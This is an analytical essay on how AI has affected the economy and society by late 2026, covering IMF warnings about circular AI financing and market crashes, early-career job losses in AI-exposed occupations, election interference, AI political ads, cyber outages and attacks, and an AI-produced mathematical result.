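This spending now supports much of the world's growth. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 even though war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that strong AI investment is offsetting the energy shock and that countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia, benefit most. The growth is also concentrated in few countries, with 32 accounting for 95% of it, compared with 54 in the IMF's April figures (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

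Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said on 16 November that the world economy "is standing on one leg, on the AI leg" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*). She added that financial stability could suffer if that leg wobbled.

### Circular financing

Part of the worry is about who pays for AI investment. In *circular financing*, a company invests in or lends to its own customer, which uses the money to buy the company's products. A chipmaker, for example, might fund an AI developer that then buys its chips. The IMF examined 14 such arrangements made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu report that investors put in about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Georgieva's later figure of just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, seems to refer to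 the money put in, while the $1.4 trillion in some headlines is the promised revenue.

Circular AI deals, in which a chipmaker funds AI developers that buy its chips, are sound if the developers eventually earn enough from outside customers. Carmakers also lend to their customers, and those loans are sound as long as the borrowers have wages to repay them. But circular deals make it harder to judge whether AI developers will earn enough, because a chipmaker's growing sales may partly reflect its own money coming back.

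Deals in which suppliers invest in their customers also concentrate losses, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that has promised to buy $15 billion of its chips, and the developer has a 10% chance of failing. The chipmaker then has a 10% chance of losing both the investment and the sales. If it had invested the $10 billion in an unrelated company that was equally likely to fail, the chance of losing both would be only 1%.

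According to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, the firms that receive the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a few firms hold most of the financing and revenue promises. The hyperscalers are much stronger financially, but they are borrowing too, because their spending is reducing their spare cash. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, up from less than 1% in 2024.

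### How losses could spread

*The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) describes how a fall in AI shares could become a wider crisis. Share prices would fall if AI developers earned much less than investors expect, or if an alarming incident with a powerful model damaged confidence. The losses could spread through a group of heavily indebted companies that own parts of one another and buy from one another. Because foreigners hold many of these companies' shares and bonds, the losses could then spread around the world.

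The IMF's other findings explain several of the links. A developer that cannot raise more money cannot keep its promises to buy computing power. Its suppliers then cut their revenue forecasts just as their stakes in the developer lose value, and lenders to both become less willing to lend. The chipmaker may also have to stop funding other customers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *IMF总裁警告：AI这条腿一旦打晃，全球金融都要遭殃* (2026), cites an estimate by Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, that Nvidia could easily withdraw more than $50 billion from the system by becoming less generous.

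A fall in share prices could also spread through household spending, because American households own a lot of shares and tend to spend less when these lose value. Their spending makes up nearly 20% of world output, according to S&P Global (2025), so if they cut it by 3%, world demand would fall by about 0.6% before any further effects. Factories in Asia would lose orders for AI hardware at about the same time.

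In the worst of the IMF's three scenarios for AI, investors lose confidence, American investment drops, and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, as the Wall Street Journal reported and 凤凰网 summarised in *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026). The site's November article gives different figures for a bust, with American shares down 20% and world output 1.1% below the IMF's baseline by 2028. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast and does not say how likely it is.

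The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027. If 2028 would otherwise be similar, the economy would still grow by about 2% in the IMF's worst scenario. Many people would lose their jobs, but the harm would be far below Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. A financial crash from AI would come close to that threshold only if it were much worse than the IMF's scenario or set off a political or military crisis.

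The IMF has nevertheless become more worried. Its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (January 2026) cited an earlier scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares reduced world growth by only 0.4%. In April the IMF thought that trouble among AI firms with circular financing would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October its stability report listed a fall in AI-related markets as one of the three main risks. The estimates of 0.4% and 1.3 points assume falls of different sizes, so the difference between them does not measure how much the danger has grown.

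### Comparisons with earlier booms

Goldman's economists are less worried, and expect AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which is within the 2–5% range where earlier technology booms peaked. They think spending will stay within that range even if it grows considerably faster than analysts expect.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, which the Wall Street Journal also reported, is more worrying. He expects the United States to spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of output a year, more than it spent on railways, the electricity grid or the internet. Georgieva also expects AI investment to exceed those earlier booms. Yet 3.6% is well within Goldman's range. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how the earlier booms are measured, since spending in a peak year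 can be far above the average for the whole boom. Goldman's forecast also ends in 2028, while Van Nieuwerburgh expects heavy spending to continue for several years after that.

A boom within the historical range can still end in a crash, as several of those earlier booms did. After the internet boom, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and it did not recover until 2015. But the American recession of 2001 was short and mild. The housing bust behind the 2008 crisis did far more harm, largely because lenders had relied heavily on borrowed money.

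Whether companies fund AI with shares or debt may therefore matter more than how much they spend. If a company sells shares to build a data centre that nobody needs, its shareholders lose money. If it borrows instead, it may default, and its lenders may then fail or stop lending to healthy firms. Georgieva said in November that circular financing was not yet huge but was growing fast and shifting from shares to debt. In October, a chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's had responded to similar worries by saying that the hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. That is a good reason to expect Microsoft to survive a crash, but it doesn't apply to the smaller data-centre companies, which owe more and earn less.

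### What small falls reveal about large ones

By mid-November 2026 Nvidia had lost more than $1 trillion of value in a month. IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva called the swings orderly and thought they were unlikely to endanger the world economy. On 19 November she said she did not see a major correction but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026). She thought a limited fall would be healthy because enthusiasm for AI had become far too high.

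Falls like these provide some evidence of resilience. Exchanges kept working, and lenders did not abandon every company linked to AI. Small shocks can also lead to better safeguards. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced trading pauses for individual shares. These were imperfect. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses made it hard for traders to work out what some investment funds were worth, but regulators could learn from that too.

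Small falls are much weaker evidence about large ones if investors have borrowed. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, having paid for them with $30 of its own money and $70 of debt. Its lender insists that the fund's own money must always make up at least 20% of the value of its shares. If prices fall too far, the fund has to sell shares and repay debt until it meets this rule. These numbers are invented:

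| Fall in share prices | Fund's own money, as a share of its holdings | Share of its holdings it must sell |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | None |
| 10% | 22% | None |
| 15% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 13% | 38% |
| 25% | 7% | 67% |

The fund could survive any number of separate 10% falls without selling anything, provided that prices recovered in between. But a 20% fall would force it to sell more than a third of its shares, and if many funds were in the same position, their sales would push prices down further and force more sales. This risk would be visible in the fund's debts but not in its record, which might make it look like a steady investor. In April the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly warned against judging risk only by recent market performance.

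Repeated recoveries may make a crash more likely, because investors who have seen every fall reverse have less reason to fear borrowing. If the fund in the example borrowed $75 instead of $70, it would have to start selling after a fall of just over 6%, instead of 12.5%. Stan reports that hedge funds' share positions and loans for buying shares have grown since 2024 and together equal about 15% of rich countries' output. This total is a better guide to the danger of a crash than a quick rebound in Nvidia's price, although not all of it is a bet on AI and many hedge funds hold positions that partly cancel out.

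Small shocks are also poor evidence of how governments would respond to a large one, because they do not require a rescue. In 2008 and 2020, governments could borrow heavily to support banks and households. Vamvakidis and Wu think governments now have much less room to do so, because they already owe so much and inflation is rising again. In the IMF's stress test of a severe downturn, most large banks remained sound, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

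Government debt and AI shares could also fall in value together. If investors demand higher interest from governments, profits expected years from now become worth less today, and the value of AI shares depends heavily on such profits. Higher interest rates would therefore make a crash in AI shares more likely and a government rescue more expensive.

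## What jobs, elections and public opinion show so far

AI's influence on employers and voters is harder to isolate than its influence on investors. Investors can sell a share within seconds of reading about a new AI model, while employers and voters react over months or years and for many reasons. The evidence is much better for jobs, where researchers can use payroll records, than for politics.

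### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together the firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The study also ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

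Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

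This happened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because of layoffs. Young workers became less likely to leave those jobs, and the same was true of other jobs. A company that used to hire ten graduates a year might now hire seven and lay off nobody.

There are some good reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the declines. They are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, and are absent where people use it mainly as an assistant. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

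But the gap shrinks a great deal after controlling for other factors. In a sample of firms observed since 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for graduate share may hide some of AI's effect, because AI is good at textbook knowledge and its effects should appear first in graduate jobs. Still, a slump in graduate hiring for some other reason would look much the same.

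The gap is also smaller in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

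Research on broader groups of workers has mostly found little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found that chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI agents could do very little. More recently, the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, found that employment in highly exposed occupations in Southeast Asia was still growing (ILO, 2026).

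### How a small total can hide a sharp local loss

These findings are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations in 2022. Losing 11% of these exposed young workers lowers total employment by at most 0.6% over three and a half years, which is easy to miss when the total grows by 6%.

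A hiring cut takes years to show up in the number of people employed. In an invented example, an occupation has 1,000 workers. Each year 15% leave and employers hire 150 replacements, 40 of them new graduates. Employers then cut hiring by 10%, to 135, by taking on 15 fewer new graduates.

| | Before | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for graduates each year | 40 | 25 | −38% |
| All hires each year | 150 | 135 | −10% |
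| Workers after one year | 1,000 | 985 | −1.5% |
| Workers after five years | 1,000 | 944 | −5.6% |

Unemployment might hardly change, because a graduate who takes a café job counts as employed, and one who stays at university and doesn't look for work doesn't count as unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI may be slowing hiring in the United States instead of raising unemployment.

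According to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs economists put the net American job loss from AI at about 11,000 a month in late May, down from 16,000 two months before, with young office workers hit hardest. That is about 130,000 jobs a year, or 0.08% of American employment, a slower loss than in the China shock, which did its damage in particular towns. If the AI losses continue, they will be concentrated in particular age groups.

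### Hiring in Asia

The IMF looked for a similar pattern in about 40 million online job adverts from 19 Asian economies. According to Webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia* (2026), the IMF found in its October 2026 regional outlook that demand for workers in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen by nearly 10% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT appeared. Lee's *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (2026) explains that the economists compared adverts within the same country, industry and month. A bad month for Indian manufacturing therefore could not create the gap by itself. Demand for the two groups had moved almost together before ChatGPT, and the exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and 2025.

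The decline appeared when AI could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, but it did not deepen as AI progressed to tasks that take a day. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reports that Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, concluded that AI is "reshaping work more than eliminating it". About 6% of firms ask for AI skills in their job adverts, and these firms' hiring has grown faster than other firms', even in exposed occupations. That is encouraging, but the reason may be that firms already growing are more likely to adopt AI.

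The number of jobs can keep falling even when the number of adverts is stable. In the invented example, employers cut hiring only once, yet the workforce shrinks for years. The IMF also expects the effect to build slowly. Only about 5% of workers change occupation in a year, and its economists saw no movement towards less exposed work. High interest rates and a weak economy may also have caused some of the fall, and online adverts miss informal jobs, which are very common in poorer countries.

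Total employment can hide large shifts between age groups, as it did in South Korea. Lee cites a Bank of Korea analysis which found that people aged 15 to 29 lost 211,000 jobs between July 2022 and July 2025, almost all in industries highly exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 209,000. The number of young Koreans is also falling each year, so AI cannot be the whole explanation, and Korean experts disagree about how much it explains.

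### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs that chatbots do most directly. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. Employment has clearly turned from growth to decline, though the fall has been modest over almost three years.

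Employment in the Philippines' call centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, even as large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. One explanation is that companies buy more service when it is cheaper. Another, suggested by the economist Emma Harrington in an interview with Fortune (2026), is that AI makes it easier to trade labour across languages and borders. If so, AI helps Filipino workers partly by helping employers replace American ones, and call centre jobs could be falling worldwide even as they grow in the Philippines.

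The doubling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it happened before ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) reports the industry association's figure of about 60,000 new workers in 2025. If both figures cover the same firms, growth was about 3% that year, compared with an average of nearly 8% a year since 2016. Growth in the Philippine industry may already be slowing.

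### A profession that changed its mind

Expectations can change much faster than employment. MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results.

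Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and the survey measured what they expected, not what happened to them. Universities hire mathematicians on a yearly cycle and also need them to teach, so no wave of dismissals could have occurred in those two months. But a student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate has to act on expectations. If enough good students leave, the forecast will partly come true, because departments will lose future researchers even if AI never replaces any.

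There are few mathematicians, and they usually have other options. A similar change of mind among trainee nurses or electricians would be much more dangerous, because hospitals cannot run without nurses, or power grids without electricians.

### What the economists asked for

Some economists want governments to prepare before the employment figures get worse. On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and two other researchers published a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories. The signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

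The statement is four sentences long (Associated Press, 2026). Its signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and could bring both mass job losses and large gains in living standards. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

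The signatories don't propose any particular tax, benefit or regulation, which helps to explain how people who disagree about most economic policy could all sign. Their statement is about what could happen and doesn't say that mass unemployment is likely, so someone who expects AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs can still sign it. A month before the statement, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

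Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The argument is persuasive for preparations that take a long time to set up but cost little if unused, such as the currency swaps that central banks had ready in 2020. It is less persuasive for a tax on automation, which would be costly if the job displacement never came.

### Automation and votes

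The best political evidence comes from industrial robots, which arrived earlier than chatbots. In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that Donald Trump's 2016 gains over the 2012 Republican candidate were larger in American areas with more exposure to robots. Something else about those areas might have attracted both robots and Trump voters. To reduce that risk, Frey and his colleagues predicted each area's exposure from how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe, where American politics could hardly have influenced adoption.

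"Political Machinery: Did Robots Swing the 2016 US Presidential Election?" calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if robot exposure had not grown in the years before the election. But Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many other influences could also have decided the result.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 Western European countries. They estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, because current jobs can hide exposure to automation. For example, a welder who lost his job to a robot and now works in a shop would look unexposed if judged by his current job. People who were more exposed were more likely to support the radical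 right, even after accounting for their views on immigration and their exposure to globalisation.

People may react politically to automation even when they keep their jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed the same people over several years and found that routine workers who kept their jobs were more drawn to the populist right than those who lost theirs. A sense of losing status seems to have mattered more than unemployment.

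AI may not push voters in the same direction as robots did. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while the people now struggling to find jobs exposed to AI are in their early twenties, and many are graduates. They may turn to the left, stop voting, or blame something other than AI. The evidence on unrest is much older, and one of the clearest cases is the unrest over threshing machines in 1830.

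### Romania's cancelled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed badly in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Its ruling referred to undeclared campaign money and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

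Intelligence documents that the president had declassified two days earlier described payments to influencers and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. TikTok's recommendation system, which uses AI to choose what people watch, then spread the videos widely. This is decent evidence of a coordinated campaign, but it does not establish that deepfakes or other AI-generated material played an important part. Neither the documents nor the ruling showed how many votes the campaign changed.

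The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. If a court can annul a vote because of suspected AI manipulation, a losing party has a reason to allege it. Cheap AI tools make such allegations easier to believe, so the suspicion could do more damage than any fake video.

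Romania held a new election in May 2025, and the authorities barred Georgescu from running. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off with about 54% of the vote and took office. The annulment was a severe shock to Romanian democracy. The country still elected a president, but five months late, and many voters were convinced that the state had cheated them.

### Advertising and polls

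American campaigns used AI openly in the midterm elections of November 2026, spending $187 million to promote AI-generated ads. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and that about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Spending in 2024 was only about $60,000. The $187 million was also under 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the election cycle.

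Many of these ads used AI as a cheap substitute for stock footage. Others were deceptive, including a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose its use, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

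None of these figures shows that the ads changed votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. AI might make ads more persuasive, but their current effect appears to be small. Fakes could also do harm without changing votes, by making people distrust real recordings.

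Americans have become wary of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. It includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

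### Discontent and instability

Instability would mean that ordinary remedies, such as finding another job or voting for someone else, had stopped working. A large majority that wants AI to slow down is not a sign of that. It may help prevent instability, because politicians who notice public opinion can pass laws before people look for other remedies, and agreement between the parties makes such laws easier to pass.

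| | Discontent | Instability | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Graduates struggle to find a first job | Layoffs rise while searches lengthen, and lost spending causes more layoffs | American firms hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, but fewer workers leave or lose jobs too |
| Public finances | Voters argue over benefits | Lost wage taxes leave a government unable to pay them | Estimated job losses are far too small to cause this |
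| Elections | Voters complain about fake videos | Courts repeatedly cancel votes, or losers refuse to leave office | Romania cancelled one election and completed another |
| Public order | People protest, sue and sign petitions | Violence spreads, or officials stop obeying the courts | AI has provoked nothing comparable to the Swing riots |

Two of these indicators have moved. The more dramatic change was in Romania's election, although AI's role is uncertain and the country recovered. The hiring gap for young Americans is less dramatic, but it widened throughout the year to June 2026 and has not recovered. Because people who have not been hired cannot strike, the gap could also cause less political unrest than its size suggests.

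The other indicators are reassuring about the present, but they come from years when employment was growing. In one of the IMF's scenarios for Asia, AI's effects on jobs appear all at once in the next recession. Firms often put off reorganising while business is good, and a manager who has spent three years learning which tasks AI can do will know where to cut when sales fall. If layoffs in occupations exposed to AI rose no faster than elsewhere in the next recession, and hiring recovered afterwards, that would be much better evidence of resilience than the 2026 figures.

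## What cyberattacks, outages and sudden discoveries have shown so far

Computer failures are some of the clearest examples of a shock because a software fault can ground an airline within an hour, whereas a hiring gap takes years to open. AI could cause more of these failures by finding previously unknown flaws in software, and sometimes in the mathematics it relies on.

### One faulty update

A routine software update caused the largest IT outage in history, with no attacker or advanced AI involved. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out the update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of hacking. Windows computers that received it crashed, restarted and crashed again.

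The update required CrowdStrike's Falcon software to check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory that it should not have accessed. In an ordinary program, this error usually closes only that program, but Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's software for checking updates before release also had a flaw and passed the faulty file, according to TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next*.

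CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft put at under 1% of all Windows machines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). Technicians had to fix many of them by hand because the computers could not start up to download a repair. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments.

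About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. Some customers took much longer to recover than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and was still cancelling flights after its main American rivals had recovered.

The July 2024 outage did so much damage with so few machines because the failures were correlated. They all hit customers of one company, and some of those customers lost a large share of their computers at once. If 1% of the world's computers had failed at random, an airline with 10,000 of them would have lost about 100 and kept flying.

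Shared software can also make a backup useless. Suppose a hospital's main system and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 2,700 years. If every failure comes from an update that both systems install, they fail together about once in 2.7 years. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, so a backup on one of those systems would have kept working. However, few organisations want to pay for two different sets of software.

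A cheaper remedy is to release updates in stages, which CrowdStrike adopted for this kind of file after the outage. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines, the same error would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But security companies send updates to everyone quickly because hackers can attack computers that are still waiting for them.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

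AI makes this dilemma worse. A model that can find software flaws helps both the company that wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to exploit them. The company can read its own code, which gives it an advantage if it looks first. But a repair protects only customers who install it, and its release can alert attackers to the flaw.

This example uses invented numbers to show how installing repairs faster can make outages more likely. Suppose a bank's suppliers publish 20 urgent repairs a month, and the bank takes 30 days to test and install each one. At any time, it has about 20 known flaws that it hasn't yet repaired. If AI triples the number of repairs, the bank can keep that number at 20 only by installing each repair in 10 days. Suppose it does this by testing less, which raises the chance that a repair causes a serious outage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

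| Urgent repairs a month | Days to install each | Known flaws open at any time | Outages from bad repairs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 30 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 7.2 |

The bank in the last row is no more exposed to hackers than it was at the start, but it now breaks its own systems about every 17 months. It would do better if AI also sped up the testing.

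The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that monitors risks to the world's financial system. After its June meeting, FSB (2026) said that software repairs were important but warned that rushed or poorly executed ones could add to the problems. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his warning that advanced AI may "materially … alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He feared that this could damage confidence throughout the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

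*FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that Bailey told financial firms and their technology suppliers to expect more flaws and faster repairs. He also wanted firms to be able to respond and recover well, and their most important suppliers to be resilient. His October letter again listed AI among the risks to financial stability. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the letter accompanied the FSB's final guidance on adopting AI responsibly. The emphasis on recovery seems right, because banks need a plan for when they fail to install a repair in time.

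Other authorities are at least as worried. In May the IMF warned of "correlated failures" and called a breach of financial firms' defences "inevitable", according to the Financial Times article *IMF warns new AI models risk 'systemic' shock to finance*. The European Systemic Risk Board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. These warnings are judgements about what could happen, not counts of successful attacks, and they are weaker evidence than their number suggests because the regulators were reacting to the same new models and talk to one another.

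MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026) reports that the European board also expects AI to strengthen defences eventually. A competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides some support for this. In its August 2025 final, AI systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43 of them. If defenders are winning, companies should be repairing more flaws and attackers exploiting fewer. A rise in repairs alone could mean either that software is getting safer or that everyone, including attackers, is finding more flaws.

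"Eventually" could also be a long time for equipment that nobody updates.

### The supermarket attacks

In October 2026 hackers attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets, reportedly making the systems warm food instead of cooling it. Finance minister Roland Lescure told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to the Associated Press report *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (Charlton and Durbin, 2026). Some shops had to throw food away, and prosecutors were also investigating reports of fires.

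The victims included Intermarché, Coopérative U, Carrefour and Monoprix. Some shops in these competing chains had bought the same kinds of equipment. France's cybersecurity agency knew of numerous break-ins involving remote-control modules from two manufacturers, Danfoss and Copeland. Danfoss said that most of its affected products were old and no longer received security updates. AI's ability to write repairs quickly does not help such modules, because the repairs are never installed.

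At about the same time, the Dutch company Ahold Delhaize shut down some of its own systems after a security problem, but its shops stayed open. Charlton and Durbin treat this as a separate incident. In *SuperValu among several supermarkets hit by Europe-wide cyberattack*, Campbell (2026) reports that a second wave hit SuperValu in Ireland and chains in Sweden, Belgium and Luxembourg on 2 November. The French attacks had been international news for three weeks by then, but a refrigerator remains vulnerable until someone finds the old module and disconnects or replaces it.

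There is no good evidence that AI played a part in either wave. EconoTimes' *Suspected Cyberattacks Disrupt European Grocer Refrigeration as UK Warns of AI Risk* (2026) reported the November attacks alongside a British forecast that criminals will very probably use AI-powered malware against the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. That forecast is about future attacks and is not evidence of who or what carried out these ones. People can easily attack old equipment with known weaknesses without AI, and The Irish Times' *Supervalu cyber attack tells us that nobody is immune* (2026) suggested that the hackers had needed relatively little effort.

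The attacks are still useful evidence of how much disruption a food system can absorb. Lescure saw no risk to France's food supplies, and with 93% of supermarkets unaffected, most shoppers could go to another one. Coopérative U said that 80 of its 2,000 shops were affected and that most of these kept their refrigerators working. If hackers had reached 70% of French supermarkets instead of 7%, the remaining shops could not have served everyone, and people who feared shortages might have emptied them sooner. Cheap AI help could let the same few hackers attack many more kinds of equipment at once, though nobody has shown that this has happened yet.

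### Discoveries that changed little outside mathematics

Some shocks come from learning that a widely held belief is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether values can be chosen for a set of yes-or-no variables so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes up to 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but the work still grew exponentially. The hypothesis held that exponential growth was unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. OpenAI's AI found a method that, for any c greater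 than 0, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. The refutation removed the support for those arguments and for others that relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, but it does not necessarily provide a practical way to solve any of the problems. For example, a method that took 2^(100n / log₂ n) steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis, yet it would beat trying every combination only for puzzles with more than 2^100 (about 10^30) variables, which no computer could store. The refutation also leaves open the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which asks roughly whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

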